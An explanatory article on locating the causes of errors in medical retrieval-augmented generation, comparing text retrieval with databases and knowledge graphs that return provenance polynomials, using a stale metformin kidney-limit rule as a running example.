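Some failures are easier to assign to a stage than others. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search clearly failed, returning text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described her. In another case, GPT-4o without retrieval correctly treated a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal because a passage gave an upper limit of 25. The passage covered the right hormone and the model copied the number accurately, but that limit didn't apply to the case, so one expert might call this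 a search error and another a reading error.

Experts agreed only moderately on whether statements were correct (0.512 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The same expert judged all four answers to a question, which makes the comparisons more reliable than this figure suggests. Still, changes of one or two points could easily be noise, and the six-point fall for GPT-4o is 12 of 200 answers.

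Kim and colleagues then tried two remedies. They trained a small model on the experts' labels to filter out irrelevant passages. They also rewrote the query by having the language model answer the question first, then searched with that answer. On one set of exam questions, this raised the share of passages the filter judged relevant from 13% to 32%.

With both remedies, Llama's accuracy was up to 12.0 points higher than without retrieval on MedMCQA and up to 8.2 points higher on MedXpertQA, two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 and 6.6 points. It didn't improve on three other test sets, where it already did well. These are the best results from several values of k, so a developer who had to choose k in advance might gain less. The researchers didn't repeat the experts' check of full answers, so the effect on factual errors is unknown.

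Neither remedy would reliably help with metformin. The old label is relevant to the question, so a relevance filter would keep it. Rewriting the query could make the search worse. If the model's first answer repeated the old creatinine limit, the new query would match the old label more closely than the doctor's question did.

Both language models date from 2024 and are far behind those available in late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The search figures are less outdated because they don't depend on the model that writes the answer.

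### Errors with the right passage in the prompt

Even perfect search would leave some errors. Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CARE-RAG* with the guidelines for written exposure therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients write about the trauma. They asked 33 questions and supplied the right passages, the right passages mixed with misleading ones, or only wrong passages.

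Errors persisted even with the right passages. Most models answered every multiple-choice question correctly, but yes/no questions were harder. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70% on them, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 80%, and the best models reached 90%. The main results don't separate the three conditions, so we can't tell from them how many of these errors the wrong passages caused. There were ten yes/no questions, so each answer was worth ten points.

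Comments from a psychologist and a psychiatrist explain some of the errors. Many models answered that a therapist may give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. The therapist typically doesn't comment on the content, but may mention how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting is legible. The clinicians thought a model could reasonably fail this question and still give suitable feedback in a real session. A developer should therefore check whether a passage allows more than one reading before blaming the model for misreading it.

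### Systems that search repeatedly

The five questions are harder to answer when a model runs several searches and uses each result to choose the next one. Suppose the system first searches whether a creatinine of 1.6 rules out metformin, and finds the 2008 label. It then searches for other diabetes drugs for patients with kidney disease, finds current guidance and recommends one of those drugs. The second search worked as intended, and the final citations are current and support the recommendation. But the doctor may never have needed an alternative to metformin, and the citations might not include the label that caused the error.

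Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, look for the earliest failure in such a sequence. If the system had enough evidence, they attribute the failure to its reasoning. If it didn't, they check the query. They call the failure a retrieval error if the query was sound but returned the wrong material. If the query rested on a mistaken assumption, they call it a search error and trace it to the first such query. The system then keeps the steps before the failure and redoes only what follows.

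In one comparison, this repaired 21.8% of wrong answers, while starting from scratch repaired 12.2%. The small model that makes the diagnosis agreed with a larger model's labels 81.3% of the time, but only 62.0% of the time for search errors. Because the larger model also supplied the training labels, this agreement measures how well the small model learned to imitate it, not how often either model found the true cause.

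In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted errors themselves so that they would know the true cause of each failure. They took questions that needed three facts and that Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered correctly by searching step by step. At a chosen step, they removed the retrieved passages, replaced them with irrelevant text, or added a false or outdated claim. The model then continued, writing its own later queries, and still reached the correct answer in more than 80% of runs. The researchers used the failed runs to test whether different methods could identify the step where they had planted the error.

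| Method | Fault at step 1 (43 failures) | Step 2 (36 failures) | Step 3 (21 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the earliest step whose passages lack the final answer | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask a language model to read the record | 26% | 25% | 43% |
| Repair one step at a time and keep the others | 51% | 25% | 48% |
| Always blame step 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

No method exceeded 48% at the second or third step, although the researchers had given all of them the correct answer, which a developer investigating a real error often wouldn't have. In a three-step run, random guessing would find the right step about a third of the time, so 25% is no better than chance.

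The method that looks for the final answer does well at step 1 only because it almost always identifies step 1 as the point of failure. It does this because early passages in a chain of searches usually contain a fact needed for the next search, not the final answer. This method is a simplified version of Doctor-RAG's idea, so its scores of zero don't show that the full system would fail. The samples are also small, and the 95% interval for the 48% runs from 24% to 75%. The failures at each step came from partly different questions, so the columns don't show how accuracy changes with depth.

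Pothuru and colleagues also tested a subtler fault by changing one fact in an otherwise relevant passage. When the fault was at step 2, the language model identified the faulty step in 49% of 51 failures, and repairing one step at a time identified it in 59%. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Why an early error is hard to locate

An early error changes everything the model does afterwards, so the record of the run contains both the error and its consequences. A later search may look faulty because it relied on the earlier error, or look fine because it returned the right results for the wrong query. Later searches can also correct some of the consequences and so hide where the error began.

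The final answer often contains no trace of the original mistake. When Pothuru and colleagues changed a single fact, the words they inserted appeared in only 60 of the 177 wrong answers. One question asked for the president of a country that had set up a truth commission with Indonesia. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" at step 2, and the model eventually answered that its sources didn't give the president's name. Nothing in that answer pointed to the false name. The language model identified step 3 as the source of the error, and only repairing one step at a time showed that it was step 2.

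Repairing steps and checking whether the answer improves can mislead, even though it seems more rigorous than reading the record. Suppose the developer replaces the old metformin label from the first search with the current one but leaves the second search unchanged. The model still has passages about alternatives for patients with kidney disease and may still recommend one, so repairing the true source of the error would seem to have no effect. Repairing a later step might correct the answer and lead the developer to blame that step wrongly.

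The other option, repairing a step and letting the model redo everything after it, has the opposite weakness. If the fault is at step 2, rerunning the system from step 1 also replaces step 2, so the answer may improve even though step 1 was fine. The researchers tested the earliest steps first and stopped as soon as the answer became correct, which may explain why the method found only 14% of the altered facts at step 2, compared with 92% at step 1.

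Some failures have no single faulty step. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore look for every uncorrected error that contributed to a failure in AI agents that use many kinds of tools. In 88 failed runs, GPT-5 named at least one step with such an error 25% of the time, while picking a step at random did so 28% of the time.

Their own method uses about 80 successful runs to learn what a model's internal numbers normally look like as a task progresses, then flags steps that deviate. It flagged at least one contributing step in 57% of the failures, but more than half of the steps it flagged were false alarms. It can also only catch steps that look unusual, and a search that returns an outdated drug label can look much like one that returns the current label, so it might miss the step that caused the metformin error.

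## How a structured store returns an answer with its derivation

A database combines records by fixed rules, so it can report how it derived each result, whereas a log of retrieved passages doesn't show how the model combined them. The derivation makes the stale metformin rule much easier to find, provided that the doctor reads the query result itself.

### From a question to a query

Suppose a hospital keeps drug rules and patient facts in one database. In this constructed example, it includes four records that matter here:

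| Record | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Metformin is contraindicated in men with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more | 2008 Glucophage label |
| t2 | The patient is male | Hospital record |
| t3 | The patient's creatinine is 1.6 mg/dL | Laboratory |
| t4 | Same rule as t1 | Generic label reprinted in July 2018 |

The database also holds the current rule, which doesn't apply to this patient because his eGFR of 49 is above the limit of 30.

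A doctor asks whether kidney function rules out Glucophage for this man. The system takes four steps:

1. It matches "Glucophage" to the code of its active substance, 9100L32L2N, and the man to his patient number. This is entity linking.
2. A language model translates the question into a formal query.
3. The database engine runs the query, looking for combinations of records that meet every condition.
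4. The engine returns the result, which here is the word "contraindicated".

In SQL, the standard language for databases made of tables, the query might look like this:

```
SELECT DISTINCT rule.verdict
FROM rule, patient, lab
WHERE rule.drug = '9100L32L2N'
  AND patient.id = 'P1'
  AND rule.sex IN (patient.sex, 'any')
  AND lab.patient = patient.id
  AND lab.test = rule.test
  AND lab.value >= rule.low
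  AND lab.value < rule.high
```

The query pairs each metformin rule with the patient's sex and test results, and keeps those pairs where a result falls in the forbidden range. SPARQL can express the same kind of query for knowledge graphs made of triples, and Cypher can for graph databases such as Neo4j.

Entity linking can fail when a database uses several names for one thing. The hospital database in *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (2026) stores concepts under trade names, generic names, Korean translations, hospital codes and abbreviations. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes FD-SCoPE, a system that answers questions from a table of 159 cancer immunotherapy trial records. Before running a query, FD-SCoPE compares each name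 in the question with the values in the table. It completed all 140 tasks modeled on clinicians' questions. Seven other methods with the same language model completed between 127 and 137, partly because they searched for names in a form that the table didn't contain. It is less clear that the matching step explains FD-SCoPE's advantage. When the researchers removed it in a test on 300 harder questions, the share of exact answers went from 62% to 64%, a difference within the margin of error.

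Translating a question into a query is harder. Frew, Bheda and Tripp (2026) tested this in *FHIRPath-QA* with questions about individual hospital records, using a query language designed for the format in which many hospitals exchange data. One question is whether the patient's last blood serology test this year found any organisms. The query has to select the test results, keep those from blood serology, keep this year's, sort them by date, take the last one and check it for an organism. If the model leaves out the sorting step, the query can still run and return a result from the wrong test.

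Without extra training, the models that Frew and colleagues tested answered at most 42% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, raised GPT-4o mini from 27% to 79%. In the main comparison, training and test questions could share templates, so the gain may be smaller for new kinds of questions. Having o4-mini write a query instead of reading the records cut its average token use per question from 629,829 to 1,609 and its failure rate on clinicians' questions from 36% to 9%. These failures can't include every wrong answer, because accuracy without extra training was at most 42%.

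A query that runs can still be wrong. In *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), 95% to 100% of GPT-5's queries ran without an error, depending on the type of question. But *FD-NL2SQL* (2026) found that models working without examples often dropped conditions or chose columns that didn't fit the question, and neither mistake necessarily causes an error. Every query that FD-SCoPE wrote for 1,500 benchmark questions ran, yet only 58.9% of the answers matched the reference exactly. Some questions have no answer in the database, and *Query Carefully* (2025) adds such questions to a test on cancer biomarkers to see whether systems recognize them.

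Despite these problems, the method is in regular use. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a system that came first of eight in a competition to translate questions into SPARQL. Researchers can use the system on the Expasy website to query bioinformatics knowledge graphs.

### Multiplying and adding records

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, showed how a database can compute the derivation together with the result. Each record has a symbol, such as t1. When a query joins two records, the engine multiplies their symbols, and when several combinations give the same result, it adds the products:

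symbol(a joined with b) = symbol(a) · symbol(b)

symbol(result that either a or b produces) = symbol(a) + symbol(b)

Multiplication therefore represents rows used together, and addition represents alternative derivations. The engine also multiplies a row's symbol by 1 if the row meets a condition and by 0 if it doesn't, so rows that fail drop out. The resulting polynomial records how the engine derived the result.

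If the database held only the 2008 rule, the derivation of "contraindicated" would be

t1·t2·t3

because the result needs the rule, the patient's sex and his creatinine. The generic label's copy of the rule adds a second term:

t1·t2·t3 + t4·t2·t3 = (t1 + t4)·t2·t3

To test the effect of deleting the 2008 rule, an editor can set t1 to 0. The second term remains, so the database would still return "contraindicated". The expression becomes 0 only when t1 and t4 are both 0. The editor can therefore use the polynomial to find the duplicate before deleting anything, whereas removing old labels from a prompt one at a time made each look harmless.

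The editor can trust this calculation without running the query again, because Green and colleagues proved that putting values into the polynomial gives the same result as putting them into the database and running the query on it. Their 2007 slides already list tracking the effects of deletions and setting conditions for trust in data as uses.

A plain list of sources would be less useful. Earlier methods returned only the set of contributing records, and Green and colleagues give an example in which two results have the same set, {r, s}, but different polynomials:

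2r² + rs and 2s² + rs

The database can produce one result from r alone and the other from s alone, so if r were wrong, only the second would survive. In the metformin case, either old rule can produce the answer without the other, so an editor has to delete both to fix it. If the answer needed both rules at once, deleting either would fix it, but the list {t1, t2, t3, t4} would look the same. The log of a RAG prompt is also a list that doesn't show how its items combine to produce the answer.

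### Counts, dates and probabilities

The same polynomial can answer other questions if its symbols stand for other values. If every symbol equals 1, the metformin polynomial equals 2, the number of ways to reach the answer. *Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases* (Senellart, 2017) uses security levels to find the lowest clearance needed to see a result.

Dates can work the same way. A derivation is only as recent as its oldest record, so multiplication takes the earlier of two dates. One derivation is enough to produce the answer, so addition takes the later date. The derivation from the 2008 label is dated 2008 and the one from the generic label is dated July 2018, so the answer is dated July 2018. The arithmetic is correct, but the date on t4 is the reprint date, which doesn't show how old the rule is.

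Two derivations are not always two independent reasons to believe an answer. Wu, Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *SPARQLcirc*, illustrate this with a graph of drug interactions in which each link has a probability of being true. Two routes, each with three links, lead from aspirin to omeprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid. The routes share their last link, p3:

p1·p2·p3 + p4·p5·p3 = (p1·p2 + p4·p5)·p3

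The two routes have probabilities of 0.680 and 0.471, and the probability that at least one holds is 0.774. The formula for independent routes, 1 − (1 − 0.680) × (1 − 0.471), gives 0.831, which is too high because both routes fail if p3 is false.

The polynomial shows this overlap only because both routes use the same record. The two metformin rules have separate symbols, t1 and t4, so they look like independent evidence even though both repeat the limit from before 2016. Someone would have to trace each record to its document and compare the documents to find their common origin.

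### What the derivation costs and which queries it covers

*ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes a free extension to PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, that returns derivations with query results. On databases of several gigabytes, the test queries took about two to three times as much computation in total with tracking as without it. By comparison, ContextCite's random removals took about 32 times as much computation as a single answer.

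Only a database's administrator can install such an extension, but people who use a public knowledge graph can instead use a program that rewrites the SPARQL query so that an ordinary server returns the derivation too. Earlier rewriting programs couldn't handle queries that follow a link any number of times, such as a search for every drug linked to aspirin through a chain of interactions. If the interactions form a loop, there are infinitely many routes. SPARQLcirc solves this by dropping any route that contains all the links of a shorter one between the same two drugs, since the shorter route is enough to derive the answer.

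Green and colleagues' polynomials cover queries that join, filter and merge records, but not queries with "not" or "except". Medicine needs these. A sensible query would skip any rule that a later notice has superseded, which means that the answer also depends on a record being absent. If t5 is a record that marks the 2008 rule as superseded, the derivation through that rule becomes

t1 ∧ t2 ∧ t3 ∧ ¬t5

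where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Adding t5 would remove this derivation without anyone deleting t1. ProvSQL supports such exceptions with an additional operation similar to subtraction. It can also track totals and counts, which need further extensions of the theory.

### Why sixteen passages are harder than sixteen records

Kim and colleagues' medical RAG system retrieved 16 passages per question. Each passage can be included in the prompt or left out, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible sets. Nobody has a formula for how the model combines the passages, so finding every set that leads to "contraindicated" would require running the model on all of them. Testing 32 sets covers about 0.05% of the total.

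Sixteen database records also form 65,536 sets, but anyone can use the polynomial to work out the result for each set by arithmetic. Short polynomials can be read without any calculation. For example, (t1 + t4)·t2·t3 shows that the answer requires both patient facts and at least one of the old rules. Other derivations can become very long, especially for queries that follow chains of links, so ProvSQL and SPARQLcirc store only one copy of any part that several derivations share.

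The most important case is when the store has none of these records. The metformin query then returns nothing, whereas a language model given no passages may still answer "contraindicated" from its training.

### Four reasons tracing is easier, and how well they hold up

The first reason usually given is that each fact in a structured store has its own identifier. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed, 2026) presents a graph of cardiovascular medicine with 257 claims. For example, the claim that an ACE inhibitor, a common type of heart drug, lowers blood pressure could have the identifier ASR_0033. Each claim is stored with its level of evidence, the population it applies to and links to its sources.

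Passages have identifiers too, and software could number every sentence. But a passage often contains several claims, while ASR_0033 covers exactly one. If several sources support a claim, they can all link to the same entry. An editor of such a graph would find both old metformin labels attached to one rule and could retire that rule once, instead of searching for t1 and t4 separately.

Identifiers for drugs and diseases also help. Metformin and phenformin have different codes, so a query for one won't return the other just because their names or texts are similar. This works only if the system chooses the right code for the question and the codes were entered consistently in the data. The hospital database, which mixes Korean and generic names, lacks that consistency. Developers can also attach drug codes to text passages, so the benefit comes more from careful entity linking than from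 the database format.

A database query is also repeatable, so a second person can run it on the same records and confirm the result. The language model that wrote the query is less predictable. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) examines epidemiologists' questions that allow several interpretations, each with its own SQL. For instance, "patients with kidney disease" could mean those with a recorded diagnosis or those with a low eGFR. To make the whole answer repeatable, the system has to save the query and the version of the database. A passage search is repeatable too, and developers can sometimes make a model produce the same answer twice, but getting the same answer again doesn't explain how the model reached it.

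A database can also list the inputs that produced a result and leave out those that were merely available, which can't be done for passages in a prompt. The derivation leaves out the current metformin rule, which was in the database but played no part in the result.

The reader still has to receive that list. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each finding against the whole graph, the facts declared as its support, and the facts the user actually receives. In a rerun of 21 financial findings, two explanations left out a trading volume that the finding depended on. After a repair, all 21 explanations were sufficient.

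The system was also applied to English hospital waiting times for August 2026. Of 532 providers with data, 91 met a 92% threshold and 441 didn't. One more provider had no usable figure, and the system reported that figure as unavailable. If the system had filled in a zero, the derivation would have listed a number that nobody had reported.

### When the query result is the answer

Whether these advantages reach the doctor depends on what happens after the query. Medical systems combine databases and language models in three main ways:

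| Design | In the metformin case | What the derivation explains |
|---|---|---|
| The query result is the answer | The database returns "contraindicated" | The answer |
| A model writes the answer from retrieved facts | The database returns the rules and patient facts, and a model writes "contraindicated" | Why the model received those facts |
| A graph helps to rank text | Links between metformin and kidney disease move a label up the list, and a model reads it | At most, why the label ranked where it did |

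FD-SCoPE returns query results directly when the table contains the answer. *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) does the same and attaches the polynomial to each result. If the doctor needs a full sentence, software can insert the result into a fixed template, so that the final wording does not draw on a model's memory.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues measured the effect of selecting records with a query instead of a model. Their 1,500 questions required finding the right trials and then working out something the table didn't state, such as a drug's molecular target. All methods used the same 27-billion-parameter model.

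| How the system selected trials | Exactly the right set | Relevant trials found |
|---|---|---|
| FD-SCoPE, by query | 84.3% | 99.3% |
| Model reading the whole table | 46.1% | 90.5% |
| Model reading retrieved rows | 44.0% | 87.6% |

A stronger model would probably miss fewer trials, but a reader still couldn't tell if one was missing. A wrong drug target is easier to catch because it appears next to the drug's name in the answer. FD-SCoPE's queries weren't perfect either, and about one in ten of the trials they returned didn't belong.

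For 299 of the questions, the model itself worked out the missing value row by row. In those answers, the query shows why each trial appears, but not how the value beside it was derived. For most of the other questions, a short program computed the value, and a reviewer can read and rerun that program.

### When a model writes the answer from retrieved facts

Mumtaz and colleagues use their cardiovascular graph in the second way. Cypher queries retrieve the claims relevant to a patient, and software adds them to GPT-5.4's prompt. They tested each of 80 scenarios without graph facts and with three different selections of them. The model chose an acceptable treatment in 94.8% of scenarios without the graph and in 88.6% with the fullest selection.

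The drop with the graph facts comes from one group of scenarios in which the evidence was too weak for a firm choice. Given those facts, the model recognized every time that the evidence was too weak, but it never made the choice scored as correct. The published averages imply that, with the fullest selection, it was right in all 70 other scenarios.

The model also had to list the identifiers of the claims behind its choice, which software could compare with the correct ones. With the fullest selection, evidence accuracy was 73.8%, and 11.4% of the model's causal claims matched none of the retrieved facts. An illustrative answer includes the claim that the blood pressure drug lisinopril also lowers LDL cholesterol, which the software flags because the prompt contained no such triple. Checking an answer against triples is simpler than checking it against prose, although software must first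 convert the model's sentences into triples.

But the model also wrote the list of identifiers. The correct chain of claims was in the prompt, where the model could copy it, and the model usually chose an acceptable treatment even without it. A correct list shows that the model could pick out the right facts, but its recommendation may not have depended on them. Similarly, in the metformin example, if an editor deleted t1 and t4, the polynomial would correctly predict that the database no longer returns the old rule, but the model might still write "contraindicated" from memory.

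MedGraphRAG, by Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Graph RAG*, gives the model an even larger role. It works as follows:

1. A language model extracts medical terms from patient records and describes each one. It does the same for papers and textbooks.
2. Software links a term from the records to a term from the literature if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.5. It calls the literature "the reference of" the patient's term. A similar step adds dictionary definitions.
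3. The model writes the relations between terms.
4. For each question, the system retrieves 60 terms and their neighbors up to 16 links away, and a model drafts an answer from them.
5. The model revises the draft several times, using increasingly general summaries.

A "reference" here means only that two descriptions have similar vectors, not that the patient's record came from the cited paper or that the paper supports the final answer. Both the old and the current metformin rules could pass the threshold. The repeated revisions make the answer harder to trace, because each draft becomes an input to the next and no derivation connects a sentence in the last draft to particular triples.

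Seven clinicians and five laypeople rated MedGraphRAG's citations above those of three other systems. On one set of questions, it scored 92 for precision and 86 for recall, compared with 86 and 77 for the best of the others. These ratings are encouraging evidence about citation support, but the raters saw only the text and its sources, so they couldn't judge citation faithfulness.

*Adaptive Knowledge Graphs Enhance Medical Question Answering* (Rezaei, Saadati Fard and colleagues, 2025) describes AMG-RAG, a system in which a model supplies even the graph's relations. GPT-4o mini extracts terms from the question and looks up their descriptions in PubMed or Wikipedia. It then infers how the terms relate and gives each relation a confidence score. The system multiplies the scores along each path, so two links with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, and ignores paths that fall below a threshold.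 Finally, the model writes a chain of reasoning for each term and combines the chains into an answer.

The multiplication resembles a provenance polynomial, but the scores measure how closely two terms are related, not whether the source is correct or current. For example, the link between metformin and kidney disease would deserve a high score under both the old and the new rule. A person can inspect the path and the written reasoning, but the model generated both.

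AMG-RAG answered 73.9% of MedQA exam questions correctly with PubMed search and 67.2% without any search, so the retrieved text probably helped. The graph's contribution is less clear. In Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's test, GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.7% on a smaller set of MedQA questions. The prompts and questions may have differed, but the comparison gives little reason to credit the graph with AMG-RAG's correct answers.

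### When the graph only helps to rank text

A graph can also serve as a search aid. HippoRAG, as El Amrani and Galárraga describe it, builds a graph from a collection of texts and ranks material with Personalized PageRank. This method simulates a walk along the graph's links that keeps returning to the terms in the question, and ranks highest whatever the walk reaches most often. Williams also used a knowledge graph to help select PubMed abstracts for summaries of clinical trials.

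Graph links can make a ranking easier to explain than a dot product does. If the old Glucophage label ranks first because the graph connects metformin, creatinine and kidney disease, a developer can find those links and test the effect of removing one. The links don't show how the model uses the label, which it receives as ordinary text. An editor who wants to know whether the model relied on the old limit needs the same removal and replacement tests as for any other passage.

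## Errors that structured knowledge hides or introduces

A derivation shows which stored facts produced an answer, but not whether those facts match their sources. A person or program turned each source into records, and querying those records cannot recover information that was left out.

### How a sentence becomes a triple

Some graphs start with expert curation, in which a specialist reads a label or paper and fills in a record. In *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023) describe this work as detailed but too costly to scale. They instead built PrimeKG, the public medical graph, by merging existing databases, many of them curated. Other developers have a language model read text and write the triples.

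Both approaches lose details. A curator can enter only what the database has fields for, and a language model has to fit a sentence into a subject, a relation and an object. Take a sentence that states the current rule: "Metformin is contraindicated in patients with severe kidney disease, meaning an eGFR below 30." A model might turn it into

metformin → is contraindicated in → kidney disease

The triple omits "severe" and the number, so it is false even though the sentence is true. If the man with an eGFR of 49 has kidney disease in his record, the database will return "contraindicated". This is the same wrong answer as the one from the 2008 label, but it now traces back to a current label, so an editor looking for a stale source won't find one.

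These constructed examples show other details that a triple can lose:

| Lost detail | Text | Triple |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Some pregnant women should take 81 mg of aspirin a day to reduce the risk of preeclampsia | aspirin → reduces the risk of → preeclampsia |
| Population | The creatinine limit is 1.5 for men and 1.4 for women | metformin → has a creatinine limit of → 1.4 |
| Date | Until 2016, the creatinine limit for men was 1.5 | metformin → has a creatinine limit for men of → 1.5 |
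| Negation | Mild kidney impairment does not rule out metformin | mild kidney impairment → rules out → metformin |
| Strength of evidence | Metformin may contribute to lactic acidosis | metformin → causes → lactic acidosis |

Details can also disappear after extraction, when developers merge relations with similar names. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, built a graph from Chinese diabetes guidelines and treated "may lead to" and "leads to" as the same relation, though they kept opposites such as "indicated for" and "contraindicated for" separate.

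A graph can keep a condition if the rule has its own identifier:

- rule 17 → applies to → metformin
- rule 17 → uses the test → eGFR
- rule 17 → contraindicates below → 30
- rule 17 → comes from → current label

A query can then compare the patient's eGFR with 30. But the extraction has to get four triples right instead of one, and a query that leaves out the comparison will apply the rule to every patient.

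### How often language models extract facts wrongly

In *MEDAKA* (2025), a graph built from drug leaflets, people checked 3,549 triples from 100 leaflets and judged 96.6% correct, 2.5% partly correct and 0.9% incorrect. Outside medicine, *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports problems in 2.4% of 6,014 triples from general research text.

Hu and colleagues found far more errors. They had Qwen3-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 extract triples from the 2024 edition of a Chinese diabetes guideline. Experts then labeled 1,888 of the triples and found 859 wrong:

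| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| The passage contradicts the triple or doesn't support it | 500 |
| The subject or object is wrong or at the wrong level of detail | 181 |
| The relation is imprecise | 93 |
| A fact that holds only under some condition appears as a general one | 57 |
| The subject and object are reversed | 28 |

The 859 errors are 45% of the labeled triples, but the researchers chose the sample by category, so this isn't the error rate for the whole extraction. They also kept triples that only one of the three models had produced, which accounted for 565 of the errors. Leaflets may be easier to read than guidelines because they follow a fixed layout, and the two groups of reviewers may have differed in strictness. The 57 missing conditions are a small share of the errors, but Hu and colleagues warn that they may carry substantial clinical risk.

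Automatic checks can miss a lost condition. Hu and colleagues score how well each triple fits the graph's rules:

structure score = 0.30 × entities + 0.25 × relation + 0.35 × types + 0.10 × direction

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The false metformin triple could score 1 on all four, because metformin is a known drug, kidney disease is a known disease, and "is contraindicated in" is a valid type of link between a drug and a disease. Even in the group that fit these rules best, the researchers estimate that only 47.6% of triples were correct.

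They combine this score with an evidence score, which has a weight of 0.7. For the 2024 guideline, the evidence score depended only on how many of the three models had extracted the same triple. If all three had dropped the same condition, the false metformin triple would have received the highest possible score. Agreement does help, since the combined score ranked a correct triple above a wrong one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But all three models agreed on 82 of the wrong triples. *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a graph that accepts a triple when two of three models validate it, so it would accept an error that two models share.

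Newer models extract facts more accurately, but accurate triples (pairs of entities linked by a relation) don't necessarily make a useful graph. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, gave seven models research papers on children's mental well-being. GPT-4.1 rated the accuracy of their triples between 3.98 and 4.83 out of 5, and its ratings matched those of human experts 81% of the time in a check of 249 triples. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but the largest connected part of its graph contained only 0.4% of its entities, compared with 15.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A query that has to connect two findings would often fail on graphs this fragmented, even if both findings were present and correct.

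The researchers then had the models split compound entities and add broader concepts, which raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure to 73.2% and GPT-5.4's to 2.0%. The added triples have only the word "split" or "abstract" in the field where the original triples list their source document, so a reader can't trace them directly to a source.

### What large medical graphs record about each fact

PrimeKG combines 20 resources into about 4 million relationships. Each relationship has only three fields: the name of the relation and the numbers of the two entities it links. A field called "node_source" names the vocabulary that supplied an entity's name and identifier, not the source of any relationship. According to the paper, the contraindications came from the Drug Central database, which the researchers downloaded on June 1, 2021. But a reader can't trace a single contraindication to the drug label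 behind it or to that label's date. A derivation over PrimeKG could therefore be traced only as far as the graph's own records.

Merging the databases also changed some of the facts. PrimeKG groups 22,236 disease terms into 17,080 diseases, so a contraindication for one term becomes a contraindication for its whole group. Grouping is hard to avoid because medical vocabularies divide diseases so differently. One lists 192 subtypes of autism, and another has 6 entries for it. Chandak and colleagues also removed the link between a drug and its side effect when the side effect was in the disease vocabulary, to keep noise out of the drug-disease relationships. If lactic acidosis were listed as both a side effect and a disease, its link to metformin would be missing from the graph even though the original database had it.

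OptimusKG, a newer graph from the same laboratory, keeps much more provenance. In *Unifying biomedical knowledge in a modern multimodal graph*, Vittor, Noori and colleagues (2026) list the source databases for each of its 21.8 million relationships. Many records also have references, and links between diseases and symptoms can have a flag that means "not". But OptimusKG allows only one main relationship between any two entities. If one database lists a drug as a treatment for a disease and another as contraindicated, a fixed priority order determines which becomes the main relationship. The graph keeps the other in an additional field and may flag the conflict, but a query that reads only the main relationship would miss it. The fields for drugs and diseases include clinical trial stage but not a kidney limit.

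To test the graph, Vittor and colleagues had PaperQA3, an AI agent that searches scientific papers, look for evidence for 4,708 of the graph's relationships. It found evidence for 70.0% of them, but also for 16.6% of 1,000 false relationships that the researchers had made by pairing unconnected entities. The test is therefore only a rough guide. It can support false relationships, and it can miss true ones, since many of the graph's relationships come from laboratory data that no paper discusses.

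### Linking each triple to the exact words

GraphRAGProv, which El Amrani and Galárraga presented in October 2026, goes further by recording the words behind each triple. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a passage and writes triples. From "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director", it can write Borhane Alaouié → nationality → Lebanese.
2. The model quotes the words that support the subject, the relation and the object. The word "nationality" isn't in the sentence, so the model has to infer the relation from "is a" and "Lebanese".
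3. An ordinary program finds each quotation in the passage and records its position. If it can't find one, it asks the model for a correction, and it won't accept a quotation it can't locate as exact evidence.
4. Each triple receives an identifier tied to its passage. If two passages state the same fact, the graph keeps two identifiers.
5. The model translates the question into a SPARQL query, and the database returns the answer with a provenance polynomial made of these identifiers.

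A reader can then select any triple in the derivation and see the highlighted words. El Amrani and Galárraga tested this on general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts, 200 each from the 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue datasets.

| Stage | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 |
| The query ran | 200 | 198 |
| The database returned an answer | 193 | 134 |
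| The system could read the derivation | 193 | 118 |
| Every triple led to its source words | 193 | 118 |

The trace was complete whenever the system could read the derivation. Most losses on MuSiQue came earlier, from 64 queries that ran but returned nothing. Another 16 queries returned an answer without a readable derivation.

These figures are probably much higher than a real system would achieve. The model that built the graphs and wrote the queries, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had the question, the expected answer and the reasoning behind it. It also received only the relevant passages, so the test involved no search. El Amrani and Galárraga acknowledge that the results don't show how the method would work on new questions. They report that an earlier system, KAG, answered from its graph for 34% of questions in the first set and 18% in the second, and searched the text when the graph returned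 nothing. KAG works differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much the expected answers helped.

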